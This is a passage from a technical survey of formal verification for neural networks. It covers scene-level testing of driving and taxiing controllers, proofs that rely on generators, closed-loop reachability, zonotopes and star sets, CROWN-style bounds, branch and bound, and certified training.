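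In the main test, a simulated car with automatic emergency braking approaches a stationary vehicle. The car starts at up to 40 miles per hour and up to 60 metres away. Radar measures the exact distance within 30 metres, but beyond that only the camera and its classifier can give a warning. The distance between the two vehicles must always stay above zero.

Dreossi and colleagues searched the pictures by describing each scene with three numbers between 0 and 1: the sideways position of the vehicle ahead, its distance and the brightness. A program turned these numbers into a picture of a car on a desert road. They spread 1,000 scenes evenly over the possible combinations, much as SobolBox does with its first inputs, and showed the pictures to two classifiers trained on ImageNet, AlexNet and Inception-v3. They then interpolated the results into a rough map of where each classifier fails. The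 map's predictions differed from AlexNet's output on about 9% of 300 new scenes and from Inception-v3's on about 17%, so the map could only suggest where to look. It did show that AlexNet recognised cars in either lane more reliably than cars in the middle of the road.

They then ran the whole simulation with AlexNet. The score is the smallest distance during the run, so a negative score means the simulated car kept moving past the point of contact.

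| Starting speed and distance | Picture of the car ahead | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | dim, in the middle, missed | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | dim, in the middle, missed | −23.86 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | dim, at the right, detected | 9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | dim, in the middle, missed | −24.38 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | dim, at the left, detected | 12.41 |
| 28 mph, 50 m | missed | 9.93 |
| 25 mph, 45 m | missed | 7.67 |
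| 24 mph, 35 m | missed | 7.40 |

In the last three runs, the classifier missed the car, but the braking system still stopped the vehicle in time. These harmless errors are hard to predict from speed and distance alone. A start at 24 miles per hour from 35 metres was safe, while one at 25 miles per hour from 40 metres ended in a crash. With Inception-v3, the search found an isolated mistake within a cluster of correct answers. This would count as a counterexample in a pixel-level study, but the vehicle in the picture was less than 5 metres away, where the car relies on radar, so the mistake caused no additional crashes.

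A second test used a driving simulator in which the network had to detect cows. The network was trained on about 800 road images and reached 95% accuracy on its validation set. The search varied the cow's rotation, its position by up to 4 metres to either side, and the strength of the red colour channel. It found one cluster of errors and one isolated error, and most of the misclassified images caused the car to hit the cow.

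Dreossi and colleagues did not retrain either network on what they found. They also linked the scenes to the driving conditions by hand. Their car had one camera and simple pictures, and they note that real driving systems combine several kinds of sensor and process video streams.

### Searching whole scenes in a simulator

Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, tested the whole driving system in a virtual environment. They combined falsification with covering arrays, a way to choose tests when a scene has many separate options. Three yes-or-no options give eight possible scenes, but four are enough to include every combination of any two options. A covering array thus finds failures that depend on a pair of choices with fewer tests. A falsifier can then adjust continuous quantities,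 such as speeds, to bring a promising scene closer to failure. The framework found problematic scenarios automatically, but it was designed to expose failures and gives little evidence on how to repair a network.

VerifAI, a toolkit that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues introduced in 2019, added a way to repair the network after finding failures. An engineer describes a family of scenes in Scenic, a programming language that can randomize details such as position, angle and weather. The toolkit samples scenes, runs them in a simulator and scores each run against a temporal-logic requirement. It can use the scores to choose later scenes. It also records failures in a table, which engineers can use to look for common causes and generate new training pictures.

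In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used VerifAI to test an experimental Boeing system. A neural network tracked the centre line of a runway from camera pictures, and the aircraft had to stay close to that line. In a flight simulator, the search found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the line or left the runway altogether. The team sorted the failures into kinds and confirmed their causes with further tests. Retraining the network on pictures chosen using these results eliminated several kinds of failure and improved the aircraft's taxiing overall.

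Retraining on scene-level counterexamples helped in this case, but the evidence comes from the same simulator that produced the counterexamples. A search that finds fewer failures after retraining also cannot show how many remain.

### Lighting and rotation as properties of the network

A verifier can also check changes to a scene, if someone can write them as a property of the network. Brightness is the easy case. If a change in lighting adds the same amount b to every pixel, the first layer of the network, with weights W and constants k, computes

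$$W(x + b\mathbf{1}) + k = (Wx + k) + b\,W\mathbf{1}$$

where **1** is a list of ones. For a fixed picture x, everything on the right is known except b. A question about thousands of pixels has become a question about one number. (Pixels that reach black or white have to stop there, but two extra ReLUs per pixel can take care of that.)

The difference matters even for two pixels. Suppose a picture has the values 0.2 and 0.6, and the network's margin is x₂ − x₁ − 0.25, which is 0.15 for this picture. If each pixel can change independently by up to 0.1, then 0.3 and 0.5 is a counterexample, with a margin of −0.05. If the lighting changes by up to 0.1, both pixels shift by the same amount, so the margin stays at 0.15 and no change in lighting can produce that counterexample.

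Rotation is harder because each pixel of the turned picture blends several pixels of the original, in proportions that depend on the sine and cosine of the angle. The simplest approach records the lowest and highest value of each pixel over a range of angles and gives the verifier the resulting box. The box contains every rotated picture, but also many pictures that no rotation produces. When a bright dot slides from one pixel to the next, the two pixels have values 1 − t and t, which always add up to 1. The box allows both to be 0 at once, as if the dot had vanished, and a verifier may raise a false alarm over that picture. The cart and trailer example had the same problem. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) reduced it in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* by bounding each pixel's value with linear functions of the angle instead of fixed numbers, which preserves some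 of the connection between pixels.

### A camera that moves by a hundredth of a millimetre

MetaRoom applies the box approach to camera movement. Ladner and colleagues describe the version in the 2026 competition, where classifiers assign one of 20 labels to objects in indoor scenes. Because the scenes come from dense three-dimensional maps, a program can calculate what the camera would see after a small move forwards or backwards or a small turn. Each colour picture has 32 by 56 pixels, with three values per pixel, or 5,376 values in all. For each question, the organisers supply the lowest and highest value of every pixel over the whole movement.

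Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright, each settled 99 of the 100 questions, with 93 proofs and six counterexamples. The camera movements are extremely small, far smaller than the shaking of a robot's camera when the robot drives over a carpet. Ladner and colleagues give the examples of a 0.01-millimetre shift and a turn of 0.00025 degrees, which moves the line of sight by about 0.02 millimetres at a distance of 5 metres. Few pixel values can change much, so few ReLUs can switch and a verifier's bounds stay tight.

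Joining many small intervals could cover a larger movement. Covering a centimetre in each direction would take 1,000 intervals of this size, which is feasible because the camera's position is a single number. But every interval needs its own box and proof, and the 2026 result covers only the intervals that the organisers chose.

A proof over the box covers the camera movement, as long as the pixel limits are right. Each of the six counterexamples is a picture inside the box that the network misclassifies, but it may combine pixel values that the camera could never record together. To show that a movement fools the classifier, someone would have to find a camera position that produces a misclassified picture.

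### Letting a second network draw the pictures

Equations for brightness and camera angle are available, but nobody has an equation for rain, worn paint or untidy handwriting. Here researchers train a generator, a neural network that turns a few numbers into a picture, and connect its output to the input of the network under test. To a verifier, the two are simply one longer network with few inputs:

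$$(s, z) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{picture } G(s, z) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{answer } f(G(s, z))$$

Here s contains quantities with a known meaning, such as a distance, and z contains latent variables, which are extra numbers that account for other variation. The property holds if the answer is acceptable for every s and z in a stated range.

The distribution-shift benchmark uses a generator that has learned to slant, or shear, handwritten digits. The generator takes a fixed MNIST digit and a description of the slant, and passes the altered digit to a classifier. A verifier must show that the label stays correct for every description within a small ball around a typical one. Ladner and colleagues list 792 inputs for this benchmark, but 784 of them encode the fixed digit, and only the eight that describe the slant vary.

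In the cGAN benchmark, a generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its five inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four latent variables for the surroundings. A second network uses the picture to estimate this distance, so the benchmark tests a measurement rather than a class label. The property is that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. A counterexample does not show which network caused the error, because the generator may have drawn the vehicle in the wrong place or the second network may have made a bad estimate from a good picture.

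### An aircraft that stays on the runway

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used a generator to prove a property of a whole vehicle, a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second along a runway at Grant County International Airport. (Sydney Katz is not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) A camera on the right wing takes pictures, and a network uses each one to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. A simple formula converts the two estimates into a steering angle.

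An earlier study of this network had found sequences of pixel noise that steered the aircraft off the runway. Sydney Katz and colleagues object that such a search gives no guarantee when it finds nothing, and that noise does not represent changes such as different lighting or skid marks. They also could not specify the set of pictures directly, because they would have had to define every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway.

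They trained a generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, each labelled with the aircraft's position and heading. The first version had an architecture that most verifiers could not handle, so they trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate it. Joined to the controller, it forms a network with four inputs: position, heading and two latent variables. The proof then follows the aircraft through time:

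1. Divide all positions and headings into small cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the range of steering angles the joined network can produce, for any values of the latent variables.
3. Use the equations of motion to list every cell that the aircraft could enter next.
4. Mark the cells that lie off the runway. Then mark every cell from which the aircraft might enter a marked one, and repeat until nothing changes.

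The last step computes

$$F(c) = \max_{c' \,\in\, \text{next}(c)} F(c')$$

where F is 1 for marked cells and 0 for the rest. From an unmarked cell, the aircraft can never leave the runway. A marked cell is inconclusive, because the ranges in steps 2 and 3 may include movements that cannot occur. Cells are practical here only because the aircraft's state has two numbers, whereas the controller's input has 128.

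Sydney Katz and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and brings it close to the centre within a few seconds, for every picture the generator can produce. This result would be more useful to a pilot than pixel-level results, and it covers an unlimited number of rounds of sensing and steering.

This required drastically simplifying the pictures. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), a later study that links several rounds of the control loop into one large network, reports that the originals were colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels. The verified controller takes greyscale pictures of 8 by 16 pixels, which reduces the input from 216,000 values to 128.

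The 2026 competition includes a related set of questions, LinearizeNN, built from the same generator and controller. Each question is whether the joined network's output stays within a stated error of a simple linear formula over a small range of inputs. The questions cover only a single step of the journey. The two latent variables run from −0.8 to 0.8, but the generator was trained on values from −1 to 1, so the questions leave out about a third of the possible combinations.

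### Why the scene-level scores are so high

The table gives the best result by any one tool on each benchmark in 2026, from the figures of Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What can vary | Settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom | 5,376 pixel values, very slightly | 99 of 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Distribution shift | 8 numbers | 72 of 72 | 64 | 8 |
| cGAN | 5 numbers | 20 of 21 | 8 | 12 |
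| LinearizeNN | 4 numbers | 60 of 60 | 59 | 1 |

On the CIFAR-100 pixel-level benchmark, the best tool settled 80% of the instances. The scene-level questions are easier to decide, but this does not mean that camera movement or a change of handwriting is easier to withstand than pixel noise. A verifier can repeatedly split the ranges of the five cGAN inputs, as it can with ACAS Xu. MetaRoom has too many inputs for this, but its ranges are so narrow that splitting is seldom necessary.

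Verification can be hard even when there are few inputs. The cGAN networks have up to 68 million parameters, and some include a vision transformer, which has operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. NNV found 11 of the cGAN counterexamples and CORA found seven, but neither proved any of the cGAN properties. On LinearizeNN, nine tools settled all 60 questions, and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, settled 15. Verifiers can also score highly by showing that networks violate the properties, as they did in 12 of the 20 settled cGAN cases.

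### Which counterexamples matter

Researchers who work on scenes reasonably object to treating every pixel counterexample as a failure of the whole machine. In the braking study, a count of wrong labels would have included several misclassifications that had no effect. Checks of local robustness can also miss failures that matter. A network may be stable under every pixel change of up to 1/255 to its test images and still fail to detect a car in the middle of the road, because that picture lies far outside this radius around any test image.

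Defenders of pixel-level checks can reply that their property is exact. It specifies a picture, a norm and a radius, so anyone can check whether a given picture is in the set. The set includes every change within that radius, so nobody has to anticipate the cause. This matters most against an attacker, who isn't limited to pictures that a camera or a generator would produce. Even without an attacker, if changing a single pixel makes the network classify a red light as green, that suggests the network relies on something other than the light. Much of the scene-level work also depends on the same tools. In MetaRoom, for example, the verifier receives the problem as a pixel box, which is a range of values for each pixel.

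In practice the two kinds of check answer different questions, and a result from one is weak evidence about the other.

 

A proof that relies on a generator covers only the pictures the generator can produce. Sydney Katz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and measured how much it might leave out. For each training picture, they calculated the distance to the closest picture the generator can produce. A picture with no close match lies outside the proof. One of their simplified generators showed signs of mode collapse, a common fault in which a generator produces too little variety. A proof based on such a generator would probably be easier to obtain but less useful.

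This measurement compares the generator only with its training pictures, which came from a simulator and from one 200-metre stretch of runway. The two latent variables were meant to capture what changes along that stretch, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. The software also shifts each picture's average brightness to a fixed value before the network receives it. The proof therefore shows little about the lighting and skid marks that were used to argue against pixel noise. Like a pixel-level proof, it does not cover a skid mark that never appeared in the training pictures.

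### Closed loops without pictures

In a closed loop, the network's output moves the machine, which changes the network's next input. The ARCH competition compares tools for such problems, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round for systems with neural controllers. The round covered four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 cases, including a quadrotor, a docking spacecraft and several pendulums. None of the cases includes images. The controllers take at most 12 inputs, and no network has more than a thousand neurons.

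In the cruise-control case, a car follows another that suddenly slows down, and the tools must prove that the gap stays safe for the next five seconds. All four did so, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds. (The fastest, immrax, assumed that the controller reacts continuously instead of every tenth of a second.) Because the network receives the distance and relative speed as numbers, the case omits the hard part of the braking study by Dreossi and colleagues, which was detecting the other car in the camera images at all.

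Some cases remain difficult even with a dozen inputs. For five seconds of quadrotor flight, CORA finished its proof in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes, and JuliaReach was not precise enough to finish. No tool settled the spacecraft case, which has a nonlinear speed limit. Sasaki and colleagues reused the 2025 cases and report that the tools settled essentially the same questions, although JuliaReach became much faster on several cases.

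Most of these proofs also end after a fixed time. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, add that automated tools slow down rapidly as the system grows or the time span lengthens. They divide the proof into two parts:

$$\psi(N) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{for every } f:\ \psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi(W(S(f)))$$

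N is the network, S the ordinary software around it, W the physical world and Φ the safety requirement. A network verifier proves the first part, that N has some property ψ. People prove the second part, that any controller with property ψ keeps the system safe, using a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument.

One of their examples is a car in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network receives the latest sensor reading x₀ and the one before it, x₁, and ψ requires that whenever both are between −3.25 and 3.25,

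$$|N(x_0, x_1) + 2x_0 - x_1| < 1.25$$

If the readings are 2 and 1, for example, the network's correction must lie between −4.25 and −1.75. Daggitt and colleagues use this one condition to prove that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives. They also prove that a continuous-time model of a medical device stays safe indefinitely.

The condition is short because the network's inputs are positions. If they were camera images instead, ψ would have to hold for every image the camera could take from each position on the road, and someone would first have to specify those images.

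## Reachable sets and branch and bound, 2018 to 2026

Daggitt and colleagues leave half of their proof, the property of the network, to an automated verifier. Most verifiers now check such properties by calculating bounds on the network's outputs for a whole region of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier divides the region into cases and calculates again. Control engineers and software engineers had each developed a version of this method, and both were applying it to neural networks around 2018.

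### Layers in place of time steps

A reachability tool for a cart calculates where the cart could be after each time step, given a set of possible starting states. For a classifier, it calculates what a set of images can become after each layer. The two problems are closely related because the weighted sums in a layer are a linear map, like one step of a simple machine, and a ReLU resembles a machine that switches between two modes. But a braking car may change mode only once or twice in a run, while a single layer of a classifier can have thousands of ReLUs.

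The tool needs a compact description of a set of pictures. One option is the zonotope, which Antoine Girard used in 2005 to analyse linear systems. It has a centre c and a list of generators g₁ to g_q:

$$Z = \{\, c + \beta_1 g_1 + \dots + \beta_q g_q \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \,\}$$

Each generator is a direction in which the set extends. For the set of all pictures within an L-infinity radius ε of a known picture, the centre is the known picture. Each pixel value has its own generator, which changes only that value, by ε.

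Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, follow a zonotope through a tiny network with two inputs. A linear layer only has to transform the centre and the generators, which is ordinary matrix multiplication and introduces no error. In their example, the two hidden values after this layer are

$$h_1 = 1 + 0.5\beta_1 - 0.5\beta_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.5\beta_1 + 0.5\beta_2$$

The value h₁ lies between 0 and 2, so its ReLU changes nothing. The value h₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU could be active or inactive. The method replaces this ReLU with a straight line of slope 0.5 plus an error between 0 and 0.5, and a new factor, β₃, represents the error:

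$$y_2 = 0.25 + 0.25\beta_1 + 0.25\beta_2 + 0.25\beta_3$$

The real output lies between 0 and 1, but this formula is an approximation that allows anything from −0.5 to 1. However, y₂ still shares β₁ and β₂ with the first output, so the zonotope preserves much of the connection between them, which separate ranges would lose (as they did for the cart and its trailer). The main advantage of zonotopes is speed. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses them to verify language models because their linear maps, sums and ranges are quick to compute.

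A star set is a zonotope with more flexible limits. Its factors α₁ to α_m obey a list of linear constraints instead of each lying between −1 and 1:

$$\Theta = \{\, c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; P\alpha \le q \,\}$$

For the undecided ReLU above, a star set adds y₂ as a new factor with three constraints: y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ h₂ and y₂ ≤ 0.5h₂ + 0.5. On a graph of y₂ against h₂, these enclose a triangle. The zonotope gives a parallelogram with twice the area, so it contains more outputs that the network cannot produce. However, finding the exact range of any value in the star set requires linear programming.

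The tool can also compute an exact result by splitting the star set in two. It adds the constraint h₂ ≥ 0 to one copy and h₂ ≤ 0 to the other, and sets y₂ to 0 in the second copy. However, the number of stars can double at every undecided ReLU.

### A parallel route from software

Software analysts already had an equivalent idea, abstract interpretation, which is the method behind Astrée. Timon Gehr and colleagues published AI2 in 2018. It treats the network as a program and its layers as lines of code, and describes the possible values with intervals or zonotopes. Gagandeep Singh and colleagues followed with DeepZ, a faster zonotope method, and in 2019 with DeepPoly, which gives each neuron linear upper and lower bounds and a plain interval.

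Control engineers and software analysts use different terms for much the same calculation. Control engineers compute an "over-approximation of the reachable set", which software analysts call an "abstract element". Both approaches produce sound proofs and can raise false alarms.

### NNV and CORA

NNV came from a cyber-physical systems group at Vanderbilt University. Several of its developers had contributed to the 2018 survey in which Xiang and colleagues called it unrealistic to expect that anyone would ever verify every part of an autonomous machine. Star sets had already proved useful for large linear control systems, and NNV extended them to neural networks.

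*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared several kinds of set on a property that holds for 42 of the 45 ACAS Xu aircraft networks.

| Method | Networks proved safe | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 2 | 3 seconds |
| Approximate star sets | 29 | 52 seconds |
| Exact star sets | 42 | 23 minutes |
| Reluplex | 42 | 7.9 hours |

The exact method also found the three violations. When an approximate set is inconclusive, NNV runs simulations to look for a counterexample and returns "unknown" if it finds none.

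Tran and colleagues also used NNV on a complete control loop, in which a network controls a car's speed as the car ahead brakes. With a linear model of the cars, they proved that the gap stayed safe if the car ahead started at 29 to 30 metres per second, but found violations when that car started below 27. When they added a small friction term to the model, the same controller was unsafe at every starting speed they tried, which surprised them. They had trained the network on the linear model, and the proof applied only to that model.

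NNV relies on CORA, a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, for the motion of nonlinear machines. Matthias Althoff, who leads CORA's development, wrote his doctoral thesis on reachability analysis for autonomous cars. CORA later gained methods for neural networks. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) describes one that works for both image classifiers and neural controllers. It uses sets with curved sides because the set of outputs a network can produce is usually too irregular for a zonotope to fit closely. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that CORA's developers entered it in benchmarks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet photographs, and that it could process many sets at once on a graphics processor.

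### ImageStar

Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) adapted the star set to these networks by making the centre and every generator an image. Because convolution is linear, NNV can run the centre through a convolutional layer and each generator through the same layer without the layer's added constants. The constraints stay the same and the result is exact.

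Max pooling, which replaces each small block of values with the largest one, is harder. Suppose a block contains 4 + α, 3, 2 and 0, with α between −2 and 2. The largest value is 4 + α if α is at least −1, and 3 otherwise. The exact method splits the ImageStar into these two cases. The approximate method keeps one ImageStar and represents the largest value with a new factor, which must be at least 4 + α, at least 3 and at most 6.

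Tran and colleagues tested three MNIST networks by almost blacking out the brightest pixels in each digit, about 15 to 25 pixels on average. In the hardest test on the medium-sized network, they proved 88 of 100 pictures safe with approximate ImageStars and 38 with DeepPoly. On the largest network, DeepPoly ran out of memory in several tests. With zonotopes, they could not prove any picture safe on any of the networks.

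Tran and colleagues had tested their own versions of those rival methods, rebuilt inside NNV. In an appendix, they also compared ImageStars with the original DeepZ on 48 CIFAR-10 pictures. In the hardest of those tests, ImageStars proved 46 pictures safe in 468 seconds, while DeepZ proved 44 in 129 seconds. The MNIST result therefore probably understates how well zonotopes perform.

Tran and colleagues tested VGG16 and VGG19, two ImageNet classifiers with more than 100 million parameters each. They took 20 pictures of bell peppers and used the DeepFool attack to find a counterexample near each one. They then drew a straight line from each original to its counterexample and checked a tiny piece of that line, for example from 96% to 96.00001% of the way. Approximate ImageStars proved 85% of these pieces safe on VGG16 and between 95% and 100% on VGG19. At 98% of the way along one picture's line,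 the exact method found an image that VGG19 classified as a strawberry, while the approximate method returned "unknown".

A line segment needs only one generator, while a full L-infinity region around a 224 by 224 colour image needs 150,528. Tran and colleagues calculate that an ImageStar with 100 generators needs about 2.4 gigabytes after VGG19's first layer. At that rate, the full region would need about 3.6 terabytes. They acknowledge that all the methods, including their own, handle large networks only when the input set is small. The VGG results showed that a verifier could process a network of this size, but they provided very little evidence about its local robustness.

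### Straight lines around a ReLU

A tool can check whether the margin can fall below zero without storing a whole set. It only needs a reliable lower limit on the margin, which takes much less computation.

The crudest way uses intervals. In the small network from the first section, with a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x) and margin m = 1.5 − (a + b), both a and b lie between 0 and 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. Setting both to 1 gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin. But a and b can never both be 1, and the intervals don't include that constraint, so the bound doesn't show whether the margin can be negative.

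Linear bounds use the triangle instead. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y satisfies

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l)$$

For the small network, the upper side of the triangle gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x, so a + b is at most 1 and the margin is at least 0.5. This bound is the exact minimum, and it proves the property for every x in the range without splitting.

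Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this into a fast general method called CROWN:

1. Calculate lower and upper limits for the input to each ReLU, one layer at a time.
2. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
3. Replace each undecided ReLU with a straight line. If its output lowers the margin, use a line above the ReLU. If its output raises the margin, use a line below.
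4. Move back one layer and repeat, until the lower limit on the margin is a linear function of the pixels.
5. Find the smallest value of that function in the allowed region.

The last step takes a single formula. If the function is w·x + k and the region has L-infinity radius ε around the picture x₀, then

$$m(x) \;\ge\; w \cdot x_0 + k - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

In effect, every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the function.

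CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. It could certify radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin, an earlier method that required the lines above and below each ReLU to be parallel. CROWN also handles sigmoids and other curved activation functions, which Reluplex could not split into two linear cases.

CROWN leaves one choice open. The line below a ReLU can be y ≥ αz for any slope α from 0 to 1, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. Suppose the small network's margin were 0.2 + a + b, which is smallest at x = 0, where it is 0.2. With slopes α₁ for a and α₂ for b, the lower limit is

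$$m \;\ge\; 0.2 + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,x \;\ge\; 0.2 - |\alpha_1 - \alpha_2|$$

Slopes of 1 and 0 give a lower limit of −0.8 on the margin, which is too low to prove anything. Equal slopes give 0.2, the true minimum. Kaidi Xu and colleagues therefore treated the slopes as adjustable numbers and used gradient ascent to raise the proved limit, a method now known as α-CROWN. Gradient attacks also follow gradients, but they change the pixels to lower the margin. Every choice of slopes gives a valid limit, so the program can stop at any time and its result is still sound.

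### Attack, bound, split, repeat

Even good linear limits are often too loose for a proof on a real network. Branch and bound turns them into a complete method:

1. Run a gradient attack. If it finds a counterexample, stop.
2. Calculate a lower limit on the margin for the whole region. If it is positive, the property is proved.
3. Otherwise, choose an undecided ReLU and split the problem into a case where it is active and a case where it is inactive. For networks with few inputs, it often works better to halve the range of one input.
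4. Calculate a limit for each case. Discard every case whose limit is positive, and every case that no input can satisfy.
5. Split the remaining cases, and continue until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

On the small network with 1.5, intervals alone gave a lower limit of −0.5 on the margin. Splitting the input range at x = 0 raises that limit to 0.5, because b is 0 and a is at most 1 for x from 0 to 1, and the other half gives the same result. Intervals with one split therefore prove as much here as triangles with none. On larger networks, designers also have to choose whether to use time on better limits or on more cases.

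Branch and bound is sound because the cases together cover the whole region. It is complete for ReLU networks because each split makes one more ReLU linear, and a case with no undecided ReLUs is a linear problem. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes each split as turning a large problem into two more manageable ones. The total work can still grow, even though each half is more manageable.

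### Beta-CROWN and the cost of a split

Splits cause a difficulty for fast linear limits. In the earlier example with margin 0.2 + a + b, the case where a is active means that x ≥ 0 and a equals x exactly. If the slope for b is still 0, the lower limit on the margin is 0.2 + x. CROWN's final step minimizes this limit over the original range from −1 to 1. It finds −0.8 at x = −1 and fails to prove the case, even though x = −1 is outside the case.

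In this example, the tool could narrow the range to between 0 and 1. In a deep network, the input to a hidden ReLU depends on thousands of pixels, so fixing its sign doesn't correspond to a simple range for any single pixel. Linear programming can include such conditions, but it is slow and hard to run on graphics processors.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a cheaper way. If a case requires z ≥ 0, then subtracting βz from the margin, for any β that is not negative, can only make it smaller. The result is still a valid lower limit:

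$$\min_{x \in C,\; z(x) \ge 0} m(x) \;\;\ge\;\; \max_{\beta \ge 0}\; \min_{x \in C}\, \bigl( m(x) - \beta\, z(x) \bigr)$$

Here C is the original region. In the example, z is x, so the limit becomes 0.2 + x − βx. Its smallest value is −0.3 when β = 0.5. When β = 1, the x terms cancel and the limit is 0.2, which proves the case. The program tunes the β values together with the slopes and can process many cases at once on a graphics processor. Wang and colleagues report that it was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

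This method became the core of α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues list later additions, including cutting planes, which are extra constraints that connect several neurons. For the small network, such a constraint could rule out a and b both being above zero.

### Why undecided ReLUs matter more than network size

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls a ReLU unstable if the calculated limits on its input allow it to be either positive or negative. Only unstable ReLUs need a triangle or a split, so the running time depends mainly on their number rather than on the total number of ReLUs. With 20 unstable ReLUs there can be about a million cases, and with 40 about a trillion, although settling one ReLU often settles others, as in Reluplex.

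The number of unstable ReLUs depends heavily on the radius. Around x = 0.5 with a radius of 0.2, the small network has none, because x stays positive. Around x = 0, both of its ReLUs are unstable at any radius. A wider range also makes each triangle a looser approximation. Its area is |l|u/2, so doubling both limits quadruples it, and the approximation errors add up from layer to layer.

In 2026 the developers of NNV timed their star sets against a DeepPoly verifier from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, on 25 MNIST images. Both tools verified all 25 at every radius tested. As the radius rose from 1/255 to 8/255, NNV's time increased from 6 seconds to 35, while the DeepPoly verifier's time stayed at about 10 seconds because it does the same calculation whatever the radius.

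Choosing the right ReLU to split can save a great deal of computation. One common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each possible split would raise the limit and picks the best. A refinement tests a few of the best candidates with a quick calculation before choosing one.

### Training a network that is easier to prove

Developers can also make the network itself easier to verify. Adversarial training had this effect in the experiments by Carlini and colleagues, but certified training aims for it directly. For each training picture, the program calculates a lower limit on the margin over the whole region and penalises the network if that limit is low. A typical training loss is

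$$(1-\kappa)\,L(\text{ordinary scores}) \;+\; \kappa\,L(\text{worst scores that the bounds allow})$$

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much provability counts.

Training with interval limits lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Suppose the small network's margin were 1.5 − w(a + b), where training can adjust the weight w and a larger w makes the network respond more strongly to its input. The true minimum is 1.5 − w, so the network is safe for any w below 1.5. Interval limits give a lower bound of 1.5 − 2w, which is positive only if w is below 0.75. Training with these limits would therefore rule out half of the safe weights. The network becomes provably safe partly by responding less to changes in the picture, including those that distinguish a cat from a dog.

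Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, can rise while ordinary accuracy falls. Tighter bounds on the network's outputs penalise fewer safe networks, but they take longer to calculate, and training repeats the calculation many times for every image. They can also make the training loss harder to minimise, so they do not always produce a better network. CORA's developers train networks with zonotopes, and the 2026 competition had a separate benchmark for certified training.

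### Clipping away what is already proved

A failed proof can still narrow the search for counterexamples. Suppose two pixel values each lie between 0 and 1, and the lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − x₁ − x₂. This bound can be as low as −0.5, so the verifier cannot rule out a counterexample. But the bound is negative only where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5, which requires both values to be above 0.5, so the verifier can ignore the other three quarters of the square.

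*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) builds this into α,β-CROWN. Verifiers usually calculate the limits on hidden neurons once, at the start, because repeating the full calculation for every case is too slow. In one of the paper's examples, it would take 10 seconds per case. Relaxed clipping shrinks the range of each input, as above, and updates all the hidden limits for the smaller region, which takes 0.3 seconds in the same example. Complete clipping keeps the exact region where x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.5, an eighth of the square, and uses it to tighten selected neurons one by one. The conditions that come from splitting ReLUs can be used the same way.

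The largest gain was on a control benchmark, where complete clipping cut the number of cases by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million. Time fell much less because each case required more work. Relaxed clipping left 92 million cases on this benchmark and took 99 seconds, while complete clipping took 84 seconds. On another benchmark, complete clipping examined fewer cases than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long.

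Clipping improves results on image classifiers modestly. With a time limit of 100 seconds per picture, β-CROWN proved 119 of 200 CIFAR-100 pictures robust without clipping and 126 with it. On TinyImageNet the number rose from 135 to 140. Adding cutting planes raised the totals to 131 on CIFAR-100 and 144 on TinyImageNet. Zhou and colleagues give upper bounds of 168 and 157 on the number any verifier could prove, so 37 CIFAR-100 pictures remained undecided even with the strongest combination.

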